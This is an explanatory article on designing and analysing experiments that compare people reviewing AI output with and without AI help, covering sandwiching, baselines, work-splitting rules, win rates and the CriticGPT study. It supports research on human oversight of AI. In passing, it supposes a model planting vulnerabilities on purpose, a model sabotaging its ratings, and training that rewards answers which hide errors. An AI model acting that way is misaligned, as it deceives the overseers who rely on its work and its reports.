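# Statistical design for comparing human oversight with assisted and unassisted reviewers

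## Comparing ways for people to check AI work

In human oversight of AI, people watch, check and correct what AI systems do. Much of this work is reading. An engineer reads a code change that a coding agent wrote and decides whether to accept it. A paid rater reads a chatbot's answer and marks each sentence true or false. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, reports that researchers consider reviewing outputs key to overseeing any AI system. People can review outputs alone or with help from software, which is now often another AI model. This help often doesn't improve the checking, and finding out whether it does takes an experiment in which people check the same kind of work with and without it.

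### Why people check, and why they need help

AI systems make mistakes that are easy to miss in fluent prose or tidy code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), which describes an automated code reviewer built at OpenAI, also allows for the possibility that a model introduces a vulnerability on purpose. Checking matters before a model reaches users too, because developers train models on people's ratings of their answers. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes how, if raters overlook certain errors, training can teach a model to write answers that look good but contain those errors.

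One obstacle is the amount of work to check. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that code per engineer at the company grew 200% in a year, and that customers complain that many changes get a skim where they need a deep read. Anthropic was launching a review product at the time. A vendor of such products also sponsored the survey that Kerner reported in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (2026), in which 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) has better data, on more than 100,000 developers. Successive generations of AI tools raised these developers' coding activity by a cumulative 180% but their software releases by only 30%, which is what one would expect if human steps such as review were delaying releases.

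Some work is too difficult for the person checking it, so more hours would not solve the whole problem. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who ask a model in plain language to build a whole website but have neither the expertise nor the time to verify the result.

A second model could do the checking instead of people. Many teams already do this in part. In Kerner's article, 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. But people and models make mistakes in different places. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checking model built at Google DeepMind that rated sentences correctly 87.7% of the time, against 75.1% for individual human raters. On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was lowest, people were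 right in 71.3% of cases and the model in 60.5%.

### What the help looks like

The most direct kind of help is a critique, a list of possible faults that a model writes for the person checking the work. In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, people judging a summary saw eight critiques, while a control group saw none. Some of the summaries contained a flaw that their human writers had included deliberately. Judges spotted it 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without them. Later work moved to software. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, for example, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models to point out problems in model-written code.

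In a debate, two models defend opposite answers and a person picks the winner. Each side's arguments are meant to expose the weak points in the other's. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of one model argued over scientific and technological claims for three turns each, with at most 100 words a turn.

An assistant can also provide information without arguing for an answer. Jain and colleagues tried nine versions of their assistant, and the simplest ones gave only search results, or search results with quotations from the pages found. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for reviewing the long, tedious records that web-browsing agents leave behind. The interface highlights the relevant passages and adds a checklist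 of the task's requirements, along with the assumptions the agent made.

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure for checking AI output, including the help people get and the judgment they must return. In one protocol, people read an answer and search results, then mark the answer true or false. Showing them the model's verdict as well would make it a different protocol, even with the same model.

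### Why the assistant's own accuracy is not enough

An AI assistant's accuracy when tested alone can be a very poor guide to how well people do when they use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants could consult a language model, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People consulting the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

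The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. Many participants left out symptoms when they first wrote to the model. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but participants frequently left it out of their final answer. The models in the study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old now, and a newer one might well ask for the missing symptoms. That would not stop participants from overlooking a correct answer the model had given them.

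The opposite failure is over-reliance, or automation bias, which means accepting the assistant's output when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues could detect both failures because they knew which of the assistant's verdicts were correct. Raters who saw the assistant's evidence, reasoning and verdicts together reached 86% accuracy on sentences it had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. On sentences it had misjudged, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, and the gain and loss roughly cancelled. Showing only search results and quotations raised accuracy less where the assistant was right (to 79.3%) but did no detectable harm where it was wrong. This was the only one of the nine versions that significantly improved overall accuracy.

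Help can also change reviewers' speed and confidence, which a test of the assistant alone would not measure. With Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface, participants found errors faster. Their accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, but with twelve participants that difference is too small to mean much. Their confidence rose most when they had accepted a wrong answer.

### The parts of an experiment

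An item is one thing to be reviewed, such as a change to a billing program in which a loop stops one step early, so the last customer on the list never gets an invoice. The reviewer is the person whose checking is under study, here the engineer who reads the change. The reference answer is what the experimenters treat as the truth about the item, in this case "The loop skips the last customer." If the reviewer writes a note complaining about the billing loop, the grader, either a person or a model, decides whether the note describes the real bug or something unrelated.

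The assisted arm of the experiment consists of reviews done with the help being tested, and the unassisted arm consists of reviews done without it. If engineers could choose when to use the assistant, they would probably use it on code that looked hard. The assisted arm would then have more difficult items, making the assistant look worse than it is. Randomly assigning each review to an arm prevents this, because only chance can then make one arm's items harder or its reviewers more skilled.

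Blinding means keeping people from knowing which arm of the study they are dealing with. Reviewers know whether they have an assistant, but graders can be blinded if someone first removes phrases like "the assistant pointed out" from the reviewers' notes. This prevents a grader who likes AI tools from favouring notes by assisted reviewers.

The standard error measures roughly how far a result would typically fall from its long-run value by chance if one repeated the experiment many times. For a share *p* among *n* independent responses, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Across all four groups in Bean and colleagues' study, participants chose the right course of action in 43.0% of 2,400 responses, so the standard error is √(0.43 × 0.57/2,400), or about 1 percentage point.

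The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from about 41% to 45%. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The formula assumes that the responses are independent. Most of these participants gave two responses, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is probably a little larger.

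### Sandwiching

Reference answers are hard to get. Help matters most on questions that reviewers cannot settle alone, but if the experimenters can't settle them either, they can't tell whether the help worked. The usual solution is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues developed in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants but less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers with the model's help, without consulting the experts or their writing. The experts take part only at the end, when they judge how well the participants did.

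Cotra's example was medical advice, where people with no clinical training try to get sound advice from a model and clinicians grade the result. Bean and colleagues' study has a similar design. Three doctors agreed unanimously on the right course of action for each scenario, and four other doctors, who had not helped write the scenarios, listed the relevant conditions.

Zhou and colleagues used sandwiching to test a way of helping non-experts specify websites, but in their larger experiments a language model played the non-expert. This shortcut is risky. When Bean and colleagues tried simulated participants, the simulated ones did better than the real ones and only weakly predicted their results.

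However carefully it is run, a sandwiching experiment works only where experts still know better than the model. Researchers in this field worry most about the case where nobody does, and a good result applies to that case by analogy.

On some tasks, experimenters can plant the faults themselves, as OpenAI did with its misleading summaries, so they don't need experts to identify them. However, planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and a supposedly clean item may contain a real fault that nobody has noticed. A reviewer who finds it is marked down for a false alarm. Trębacz and colleagues had a similar problem with their automated reviewer. Their test set held only issues that people had already identified, so when the software raised something new, they could not score it without asking a person.

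### An invented trial

Suppose a software company is deciding whether to buy an assistant that critiques code changes. The company, the trial and all its numbers are invented.

The trial has 24 reviewers and 48 code changes. The company has planted one bug in each of 24 changes and left the other 24 clean. Each reviewer checks 4 buggy and 4 clean changes with the assistant, and another 4 of each without it. A computer decides at random which changes a reviewer gets and which of them the reviewer checks with the assistant. Each arm therefore has 96 reviews of buggy code and 96 of clean code. The trial produces 384 reviews in total, an average of eight per change.

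| Invented trial | Unassisted arm | Assisted arm |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of buggy code | 96 | 96 |
| Bugs found | 48 | 60 |
| Reviews of clean code | 96 | 96 |
| False alarms | 12 | 24 |
| Mean time per review | 30 minutes | 24 minutes |

Someone responsible for the product's reliability might say the assistance worked, because recall, the share of real faults that reviewers find, rose from 50% to 62.5% and reviews took a fifth less time. The engineers who have to answer the bug reports might disagree, because the false alarm rate, the share of clean changes on which reviewers report a fault, doubled from 12.5% to 25%. The number of correct verdicts doesn't settle the question, because it was 132 out of 192 both with and without assistance. Unassisted reviewers were right about 48 buggy changes and 84 clean ones, and assisted reviewers were right about 60 and 72.

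The assistant may only have made reviewers more willing to report bugs, in which case they would catch more bugs and raise more false alarms without understanding the code any better. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed bug is compared with a wasted investigation, and on how common bugs are. Half of the changes in the trial are buggy, and in a codebase where far fewer are, the extra false alarms would outnumber the extra catches. The six minutes saved are also ambiguous, since a reviewer can save time by finding the bug sooner or by reading less.

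The difference in recall could also be due to chance. Even if all 96 reviews of buggy code in an arm were independent, each recall figure would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is large compared with a difference of 12.5 points. The reviews are not independent, because the same 24 people reviewed the same 24 bugs. One reviewer who believed everything the assistant wrote could account for several of the extra catches and several of the false alarms. The company cannot tell from these totals whether another 24 reviewers would make the twelve extra catches again.

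## Which effect to estimate, and against which baseline

The company has to decide which comparison it cares about before it considers the role of chance. Its trial compares engineers who have the assistant with engineers who don't. The company might also want to know how well the assistant would do alone, or whether to let it handle some changes alone and send the rest to people. An assistant can make engineers better at finding bugs even if they are still worse at it than the assistant alone.

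### The same item with and without help

Statisticians define the effect of a treatment through potential outcomes, the results that one case would have with and without the treatment. Suppose one engineer reviews the billing change whose loop skips the last customer. Let *Y*(1) be 1 if the engineer would find the bug with the assistant and 0 if not, and define *Y*(0) the same way for a review without the assistant. The assistant's effect on this review is *Y*(1) − *Y*(0). It is 1 if the engineer would find the bug only with the assistant, and 0 if the engineer would find it either way or miss it either way. It is −1 if the assistant distracts the engineer from a bug they would otherwise have found.

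Nobody can observe both outcomes, because an engineer who has already seen the bug can't read the code afresh. An experiment can only estimate the average of *Y*(1) − *Y*(0) over many reviewers and items, and this average is called the estimand. Random assignment makes the difference between the two arms an unbiased estimate, meaning that over many repetitions of the random draw, the differences would average to the estimand.

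A full statement of the estimand specifies the outcome, the reviewers, the items and the two conditions, and changing any of these can change the answer. In the invented trial, for example, assistance raised recall but left the share of correct verdicts unchanged. The unassisted condition also needs a definition, since an engineer who can run the code and search the web is a stronger baseline than one who can only read the code.

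### Unaided people or the AI alone

In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate on their own, an AI was 73% accurate, and people who saw the AI's prediction were 69% accurate. The AI's help raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but the AI alone was still 4 points more accurate than people with its help. The same researchers also had participants classify pictures of birds, using the same interface and an equally accurate AI. On that task, people were 81% accurate alone, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%.

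Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, suggest that the contrast arises because people who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at telling when to trust it. The hotel and bird results come from their meta-analysis, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39).

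The second figure combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI alone by 0.46 where people were stronger, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was stronger. Neither explanations from the AI nor displays of its confidence made a significant difference, but the type of task did. Combinations did worse than the stronger of the two alone when people had to choose among fixed options, as a reviewer does when accepting or rejecting a change, and did better on tasks such as writing.

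These averages are a poor guide to any particular protocol because the experiments' results varied far more than chance would explain. Most of the experiments also predate today's assistants, and the overall loss disappears in those from 2022 and 2023. But newer work still supports the finding that people are bad at combining their judgment with an AI's. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen for themselves.

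The right baseline depends on what would replace assisted review. If a law requires a person to decide, the AI alone is not an option, so the right comparison is the unaided person. In AI oversight, the assistant is sometimes the model whose answers are under review. Using the AI alone then means accepting all of the model's answers unchecked, and reviewers who do worse than that have reduced accuracy by checking. There can still be reasons to keep them. Jain and colleagues point out that a future model might deliberately sabotage its ratings, a risk that its average accuracy on ordinary items would not reveal.

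Researchers can often get the AI-alone figure easily by running the assistant on the items they already have. This is harder when reviewers' decisions determine which reference answers can be observed. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, which studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. In a random subset of hearings, the judge saw an algorithm's recommendation either to release the arrested person without payment or to demand cash bail. When the judge demanded bail, nobody could observe how the person would have behaved if released without it.

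Randomisation solves part of this problem. Apart from chance, the share of people who would behave well if released is the same in both arms. If the judge correctly releases three more people per hundred with the recommendation, the judge must also demand unnecessary bail from three fewer. So the researchers could calculate the difference in error rates between the arms without knowing the error rate in either. They found no significant difference. For the algorithm alone they could calculate only upper and lower limits, since it never made the decision, but these were enough to establish that it would have done worse than the judge on two of the three outcomes they studied. Outcomes are also missing in code review when a reviewer blocks a change and nobody runs it.

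### Two experiments with a model that is often right

In the first sandwiching experiment, people and a model seemed to achieve more together than either could alone. Bowman and colleagues had participants answer 100 multiple-choice questions with a chat assistant and then 100 without it. One group answered exam questions on school and professional subjects from the MMLU benchmark. Another answered questions from the QuALITY reading test about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too short to read the story.

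| Accuracy in Bowman and colleagues' experiment | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| Participants with the model | 75% | 77% |

The two rows for the model show how much the AI-alone baseline depends on effort. In the better method, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and a scoring model picked the attempt it rated highest. The participants' lead over the model's direct answers was almost twice as large as their lead over this method. A better method can also raise the unaided baseline. When Bowman and colleagues pooled the unaided participants' exam answers in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 57% to 66%, level with the model's better method.

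The experiment was a small demonstration with five participants per task. The researchers dropped one participant from each task because, without help, that person scored far above the model (84% on the exams, 89% on the stories). This fits sandwiching, which needs participants who know less than the model, but it narrows the estimand to such people. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Someone overseeing a model on questions nobody can answer would get no such feedback.

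Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed these data in *Confirmation bias* and proposed a less encouraging explanation for the exam results. Participants may have simply answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, without the person ever catching the model in a mistake.

If participants either know an answer or guess among four options, their unaided score of 57% means that they know about 43% of the answers and gain another 14 points from lucky guesses. If they ask the model about the other 57% of questions instead of guessing, and it gets 57% of those right, they gain 33 points and reach 76%, close to the 75% that the real participants scored. The match is partly luck, since a model probably does worse than usual on questions that people find hard, and people are sometimes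 wrong about what they know.

Recchia and colleagues' evidence for the strategy is conversation length. On exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. A replication showed a larger gap, 3.6 against 5.8. This fits people answering at once when they know and deferring quickly when they don't, but it also fits difficult questions causing both long conversations and wrong answers. On the story questions, where participants could check the model's claims against the text, length made no difference.

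If the strategy does explain the exam results, those results are weak evidence about more capable models. The gain comes from things that people know and the model doesn't, and there are fewer such things as models improve.

For their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues therefore chose questions that most people would know little about. They recruited 192 participants online and gave each of them four questions, each with two possible answers. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The researchers had recorded the model's answers in advance and arranged the questions so that it was right on exactly three of each participant's four. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

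The participants first gave their own answer and a probability that it was right. Then they questioned the model, for about seven minutes per question in all, and gave a final answer. Half of them also read arguments the model had written for each of the two answers, which the researchers hoped would stop people from looking only for support for the answer they already favoured.

The researchers preregistered eight hypotheses, publishing their predictions and planned analyses before running the experiment. One was that participants with the model would be more accurate than the model alone. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the confidence interval around the final figure ran from 68% to 74%, below the model's own 75%, which they would have matched by accepting every answer it gave.

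Participants who had read both arguments scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but their improvement over their first answers was not significantly larger. They were clearly more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong, but this comparison was not planned, so it needs a new experiment to confirm it. A related planned test of whether the arguments made people better at following the model only when it was right found no significant effect.

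The rise from 55% to 71% may not be due to assistance alone. The same person answered the same question both times, as in the ideal comparison of *Y*(1) with *Y*(0), but the second answer came after several more minutes of thought, and the first was a guess without any tools. A second experiment by Recchia and colleagues suggests how much these differences can matter. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions of the same kind. For each, the freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by the model, which made no significant difference (73% correct with it, 74% without).

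Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI output and averaged 73%. The researchers had not assigned these people at random, and the scores ranged from 50% to 90%, so the average has a standard error of almost 4 points. Still, GPT-4's answers may have added nothing to what people could find with a search engine. Comparing final answers with first guesses would have attributed the whole improvement to the model.

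### Splitting the work

A third baseline assigns the AI the items on which it is confident and assigns people the rest. If assisted reviewers are no more accurate than this arrangement, an organisation could match their accuracy while paying people to review fewer items.

Jain and colleagues tested such a rule on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. They ran their fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured the model's confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict. For the 280 sentences with confidence of 62% or lower, they instead used the majority vote of unaided human raters.

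The model was right on about 92% of the sentences left to it, and the raters did better than the model on the uncertain ones. This split was 89.3% accurate overall, compared with 87.7% for the model alone and 80.6% for a human majority vote on every sentence. Giving the raters the assistant for every sentence improved their accuracy, but not beyond the model's own.

Jain and colleagues then gave the raters in the split some help. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when raters handled the 280 uncertain sentences with search results and quotations, but no verdict from the model. Some of the 2-point gain may have come from practice, because the researchers had opened this round to people who had practised in earlier ones. When practised raters later did the same job unaided, the split reached 90.3%, and by then the assistant no longer improved their accuracy.

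Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, compared the options more directly, also on fact-checking. Their plan for the main test, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), called for 2,000 participants to each judge eight claims under each of several policies. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and leaving the rest to unaided people worked about as well as also showing those people the AI's prediction. That makes sense, because the AI's prediction gives little information in the remaining cases. When people handled all the cases, seeing the predictions helped them, but they were less accurate than the AI on the cases it was confident about because they put too much faith in their own judgment.

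The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the results with GPT-5.6 Sol. The best arrangement would still send some claims to people, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone.

Unlike assisted review, split-work rules require someone to find out where the AI can safely work alone. Jain and colleagues chose their cutoff of 62% because it gave some of the best results on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which probably overstates the rule's accuracy a little. A fair test would set the cutoff on one batch of items and measure accuracy on another, and both batches would need reference answers. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) treats this as a separate statistical problem and derives a minimum amount of expert checking that safe delegation requires.

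People and AI can also judge every item separately, and a formula can then combine their answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for some 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because the two made different errors that tended to cancel out. No doctor in such a group has to decide how far to trust the AI, the step that went wrong for the radiologists.

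### Right advice, wrong advice and the headline figure

An overall average can hide over-reliance. It did so in Jain and colleagues' study when raters saw the model's verdict with its evidence and reasoning. Raters still over-relied on the model when this display also included its confidence, and they did so when they saw only the verdict and a confidence score. The verdict alone did no statistically significant harm. Neither a pair of opposing, debate-style write-ups nor plain search results had a detectable effect, perhaps because raters ignored them.

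Experimenters have to decide what counts as wrong advice. Jain and colleagues classified advice by the model's final verdict, but the quotations it had collected could be sound even when the verdict was mistaken. Recchia and colleagues used the answer the model had given before the experiment. Participants overcame a wrong answer in 72 conversations, but in 20 of those the model had argued for the correct answer when the participant asked. Participants succeeded in only 40 by drawing contradictions out of the model or piecing the answer together from what it told them. The company in the invented trial should therefore save every critique its engineers see, so it can later sort the reviews by the advice the engineers actually received.

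Once the results are split, it is easy to see how the assistant's error rate drives the headline figure. If the assistant is wrong on a share *w* of the items, then

overall accuracy = (1 − *w*) × accuracy when it is right + *w* × accuracy when it is wrong.

In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, each of the 192 participants had one question on which the model was wrong. They answered 72 of these correctly, or 37.5%. Across all questions, 71% of the 768 answers were correct, or about 545. About 473 of those were on the 576 questions where the model was right, an accuracy of 82%. With *w* = 0.25, the formula gives 0.75 × 82% + 0.25 × 37.5%, which is the reported 71%. The formula can also combine these two accuracies using other values of *w*.

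| Share of questions the model gets right | Model alone | Same participants with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 55% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 75% (the actual experiment) | 75% | 71% |
| 90% | 90% | 78% |

With a model that is right half the time, these participants would beat it by 10 points, and the researchers could have reported that people and AI do better together. With a model that is right 90% of the time, they would trail it by 12 points. They would match a model that is right on about 68% of questions. The comparison with unaided people also changes. If unaided accuracy stays at 55%, the help adds 23 points with the best model in the table and nothing with the worst.

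Experimenters often choose what share of the advice is wrong. Research on debate commonly uses a baseline called consultancy, in which a model argues for an answer the experimenters assign, which is wrong half the time. A judge who always believes the model will then be right on 50% of questions, so this baseline is easy to beat. Recchia and colleagues favour open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it would have given anyway. In 2025, they knew of no published test in which human judges using another oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy with a modern model.

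The model's error rate affects comparisons between two kinds of help in the same way. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, reading arguments for both answers was associated with a 4-point gain overall. If all of it came from the quarter of questions where the model was wrong, the gain on those questions was about 16 points. If the model had been wrong on half the questions, that 16-point gain would have raised the overall score by 8 points.

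Including more wrong advice than reviewers would meet in practice gives a more precise estimate of how they respond to it. The 37.5% above comes from 192 answers and has a standard error of about 3.5 points, while the 82% comes from three times as many answers and has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Splitting the advice evenly between right and wrong would measure both rates with similar precision, and the experimenters could then reweight the results to a realistic error rate.

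Reweighting assumes, however, that reviewers would treat each piece of advice the same way at any error rate. Recchia and colleagues told participants that the model was right most of the time. People who kept finding mistakes would trust it less, and would probably reject more of its good advice along with the bad. Reweighting also assumes that the questions stay similar, but those a stronger model gets wrong may also be harder for people. The 90% row in the table is therefore a projection, and testing it would require reviewers to work with a model that good.

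## Pairwise win rates

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from tasks where a grader only has to compare an answer with a key. Many reviews are free text, though. If an engineer writes three comments on a code change, one might describe a real bug, one might be mistaken and one might be a matter of taste, so a grader can't mark the whole review right or wrong. Experimenters therefore often show graders two reviews of the same item and ask which is better. An arm's win rate is the share of these comparisons that it wins.

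Comparing reviews side by side removes some of the noise in grading. If graders score reviews one at a time from 1 to 7, one grader's 4 may be another's 6, so a review's score depends partly on who graded it. A grader who sees both reviews applies the same standard to both. However, a win rate is only relative, so an arm can win every comparison while missing most of the bugs, as long as the other arm does worse.

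### From preferences to ratings

The usual formula counts a tie as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

Suppose the company in the invented trial gives graders 80 pairs, each with an assisted and an unassisted review of the same change. The graders prefer the assisted review in 40 pairs and the unassisted one in 24, and they call 16 ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the assisted arm's win rate is (40 + 8)/80, or 60%.

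With more than two arms, researchers often summarise all the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each arm a single strength. The chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, express the same model on a different scale:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Here R_A and R_B are the two ratings. The win rate depends only on the difference between them, and every 400 points of difference multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A win rate *p* corresponds to a rating difference of 400 × log₁₀(*p*/(1 − *p*)). For example, a win rate of 62.8% gives odds of 0.628/0.372, or about 1.69, which corresponds to 91 points.

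The model also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody made. If A is 91 points above B, and B is 91 points above C, then A should beat C 74% of the time.

### CriticGPT

The best-known use of this design in AI oversight is the 2024 test of CriticGPT, a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that McAleese and colleagues trained to critique code. The model is long out of date, but most of the design is still worth copying.

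The researchers used two sets of code written by ChatGPT, mostly in Python. For one set, contractors planted subtle bugs in the code and recorded what they had done. The researchers asked them to check that a critic model missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The other set contained natural bugs that a contractor had already caught while rating ChatGPT's answers. As one would expect from this selection, these bugs were less severe and easier for people to find.

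The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who produced ChatGPT's training data, and they reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. In the assisted arm, the review form was pre-filled with CriticGPT's comments. Contractors often kept these comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often reworded them or added their own. Pre-filling is a strong kind of help because accepting a comment takes no effort.

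Graders came from the same pool but never graded their own critiques. They saw four critiques of the same code together, along with a description of the known bug, without knowing who or what had written each critique. They rated each one on seven-point scales for whether it included the known bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, whether it contained a nitpick (a trivial complaint) or an invented bug, how concise it was, and how good it was overall compared with the others. On each question, the critique with the higher score won the comparison.

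Without the separate questions, a preference would be hard to interpret. One critique might find a serious bug but also make a false claim, while another makes two trivial complaints and no errors. Graders could reasonably disagree about which is better.

On the planted bugs, graders preferred the models' critiques to those of unassisted people more than 80% of the time, a lead of over 240 Elo points. The lead was much smaller on the natural bugs:

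| Comparison on natural bugs | Win rate | Published 69% interval | Approximate 95% interval | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against unassisted people | 62.8% | 60.5 to 65.1 | 58 to 67 | 91 |
| People with CriticGPT against unassisted people | 60.4% | 58.0 to 62.8 | 56 to 65 | 73 |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6 to 65.8 | 57 to 69 | 90 |

McAleese and colleagues published 69% intervals, so readers who assume the usual 95% will think the estimates are more precise than they are. A 69% interval extends only about 1.015 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, so converting it to a 95% interval multiplies its width by 1.93. Even the wider intervals may be too narrow if the calculation didn't account for the same contractors grading many critiques. In *StudentBench* (2026), where 51 experts compared the work of AI tutors, some differences between models were no longer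 significant once the analysis accounted for repeated reviewers.

On the ratings separate from overall preference, people with CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than people without it, but they also included more nitpicks and invented bugs. CriticGPT alone wrote critiques that were about as comprehensive as those from assisted people but contained more nitpicks and invented bugs.

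CriticGPT also had an advantage with these graders. The researchers had trained it to earn high overall ratings from contractors, so its win rate partly measures how well it had learned what contractors like.

### What the CriticGPT figures leave open

The 60.4% win rate in the table is good evidence that graders preferred critiques written by people with CriticGPT to those written by people without it. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) makes the stronger claim that people with help outperformed people without it 60% of the time.

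Against unassisted people, CriticGPT alone won 62.8% of comparisons and assisted people won 60.4%. These figures don't show whether people improved CriticGPT's critiques or made them worse. Contractors who submitted the pre-filled comments unchanged would be expected to win about 62.8% of comparisons, because the critiques would be CriticGPT's own. If the two estimates were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between them would run from about 4 points in favour of assisted people to 9 points in favour of CriticGPT.

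The Elo model predicts from the two rows that CriticGPT would beat the assisted people 52.5% of the time, but this prediction relies entirely on comparisons with a common opponent. Graders could test it by comparing the two directly. The ratings for nitpicks and invented bugs do suggest that people contributed something, probably by deleting some of the critic's mistakes.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers, most of them not about code, that one contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer and the critique together. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

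The 24% is a share of the answers the critic flagged, while the 6% seems to be a share of answers rated flawless in general. Suppose that 6 in every 100 answers rated flawless are bad, and that second contractors always notice this without help. If the critic flags 25 of the 100, including all 6 bad ones, contractors will mark down 6 of the 25, or 24%, whether or not they read the critiques. The critic would then be useful for choosing which answers to check again, but would not have improved anyone's judgment. To measure its effect on judgment, the researchers would have needed to give second contractors the same flagged answers with and without the critiques.

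McAleese and colleagues also tried a harder test with objective answers. They collected pairs of programs written for difficult programming competition problems, one that passed the problem's tests and one that failed. Contractors saw critiques of both and had 20 minutes to pick the program that worked, without running either. The critiques did not help significantly.

This doesn't contradict the 62.8%, because the researchers used an earlier critic and different code. They suspect the critic was at a disadvantage, since they sampled many programs to find pairs that would challenge people but only one critique of each program. Today's models would probably do much better. Still, a test like this is a valuable check on a preference result, because a persuasive but false critique of the working program might win a preference comparison, but here it makes people choose the wrong program.

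### When graders disagree or make mistakes

Contractors in the CriticGPT study often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall. They disagreed most on a random sample of poorly rated answers from ChatGPT's training data, and agreed significantly more often on code that had a planted bug and came with a description of it. They also agreed more about whether a critique included the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Without a reference answer, a grader may not realise that an obscure complaint is correct.

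Random mistakes by graders pull win rates toward 50%. Suppose a fully informed grader would prefer the assisted review in 75 of 100 pairs, but the actual graders reach the informed verdict only 80% of the time. They will choose the assisted review in 60 of the 75 pairs it deserves to win, and by mistake in 5 of the other 25. The experiment then reports a win rate of 65%. If *t* is the true win rate and *a* is the graders' accuracy, the observed rate is

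*w* = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *t*)

and solving for the true rate gives

*t* = (*w* − (1 − *a*)) / (2*a* − 1)

The correction widens the interval. With 80% grader accuracy, it divides the distance from 50% by 0.6, so 65% plus or minus 5 points becomes 75% plus or minus about 8 points. Uncorrected win rates from studies with different graders aren't comparable, because the same assistant will look better with careful graders than with careless ones.

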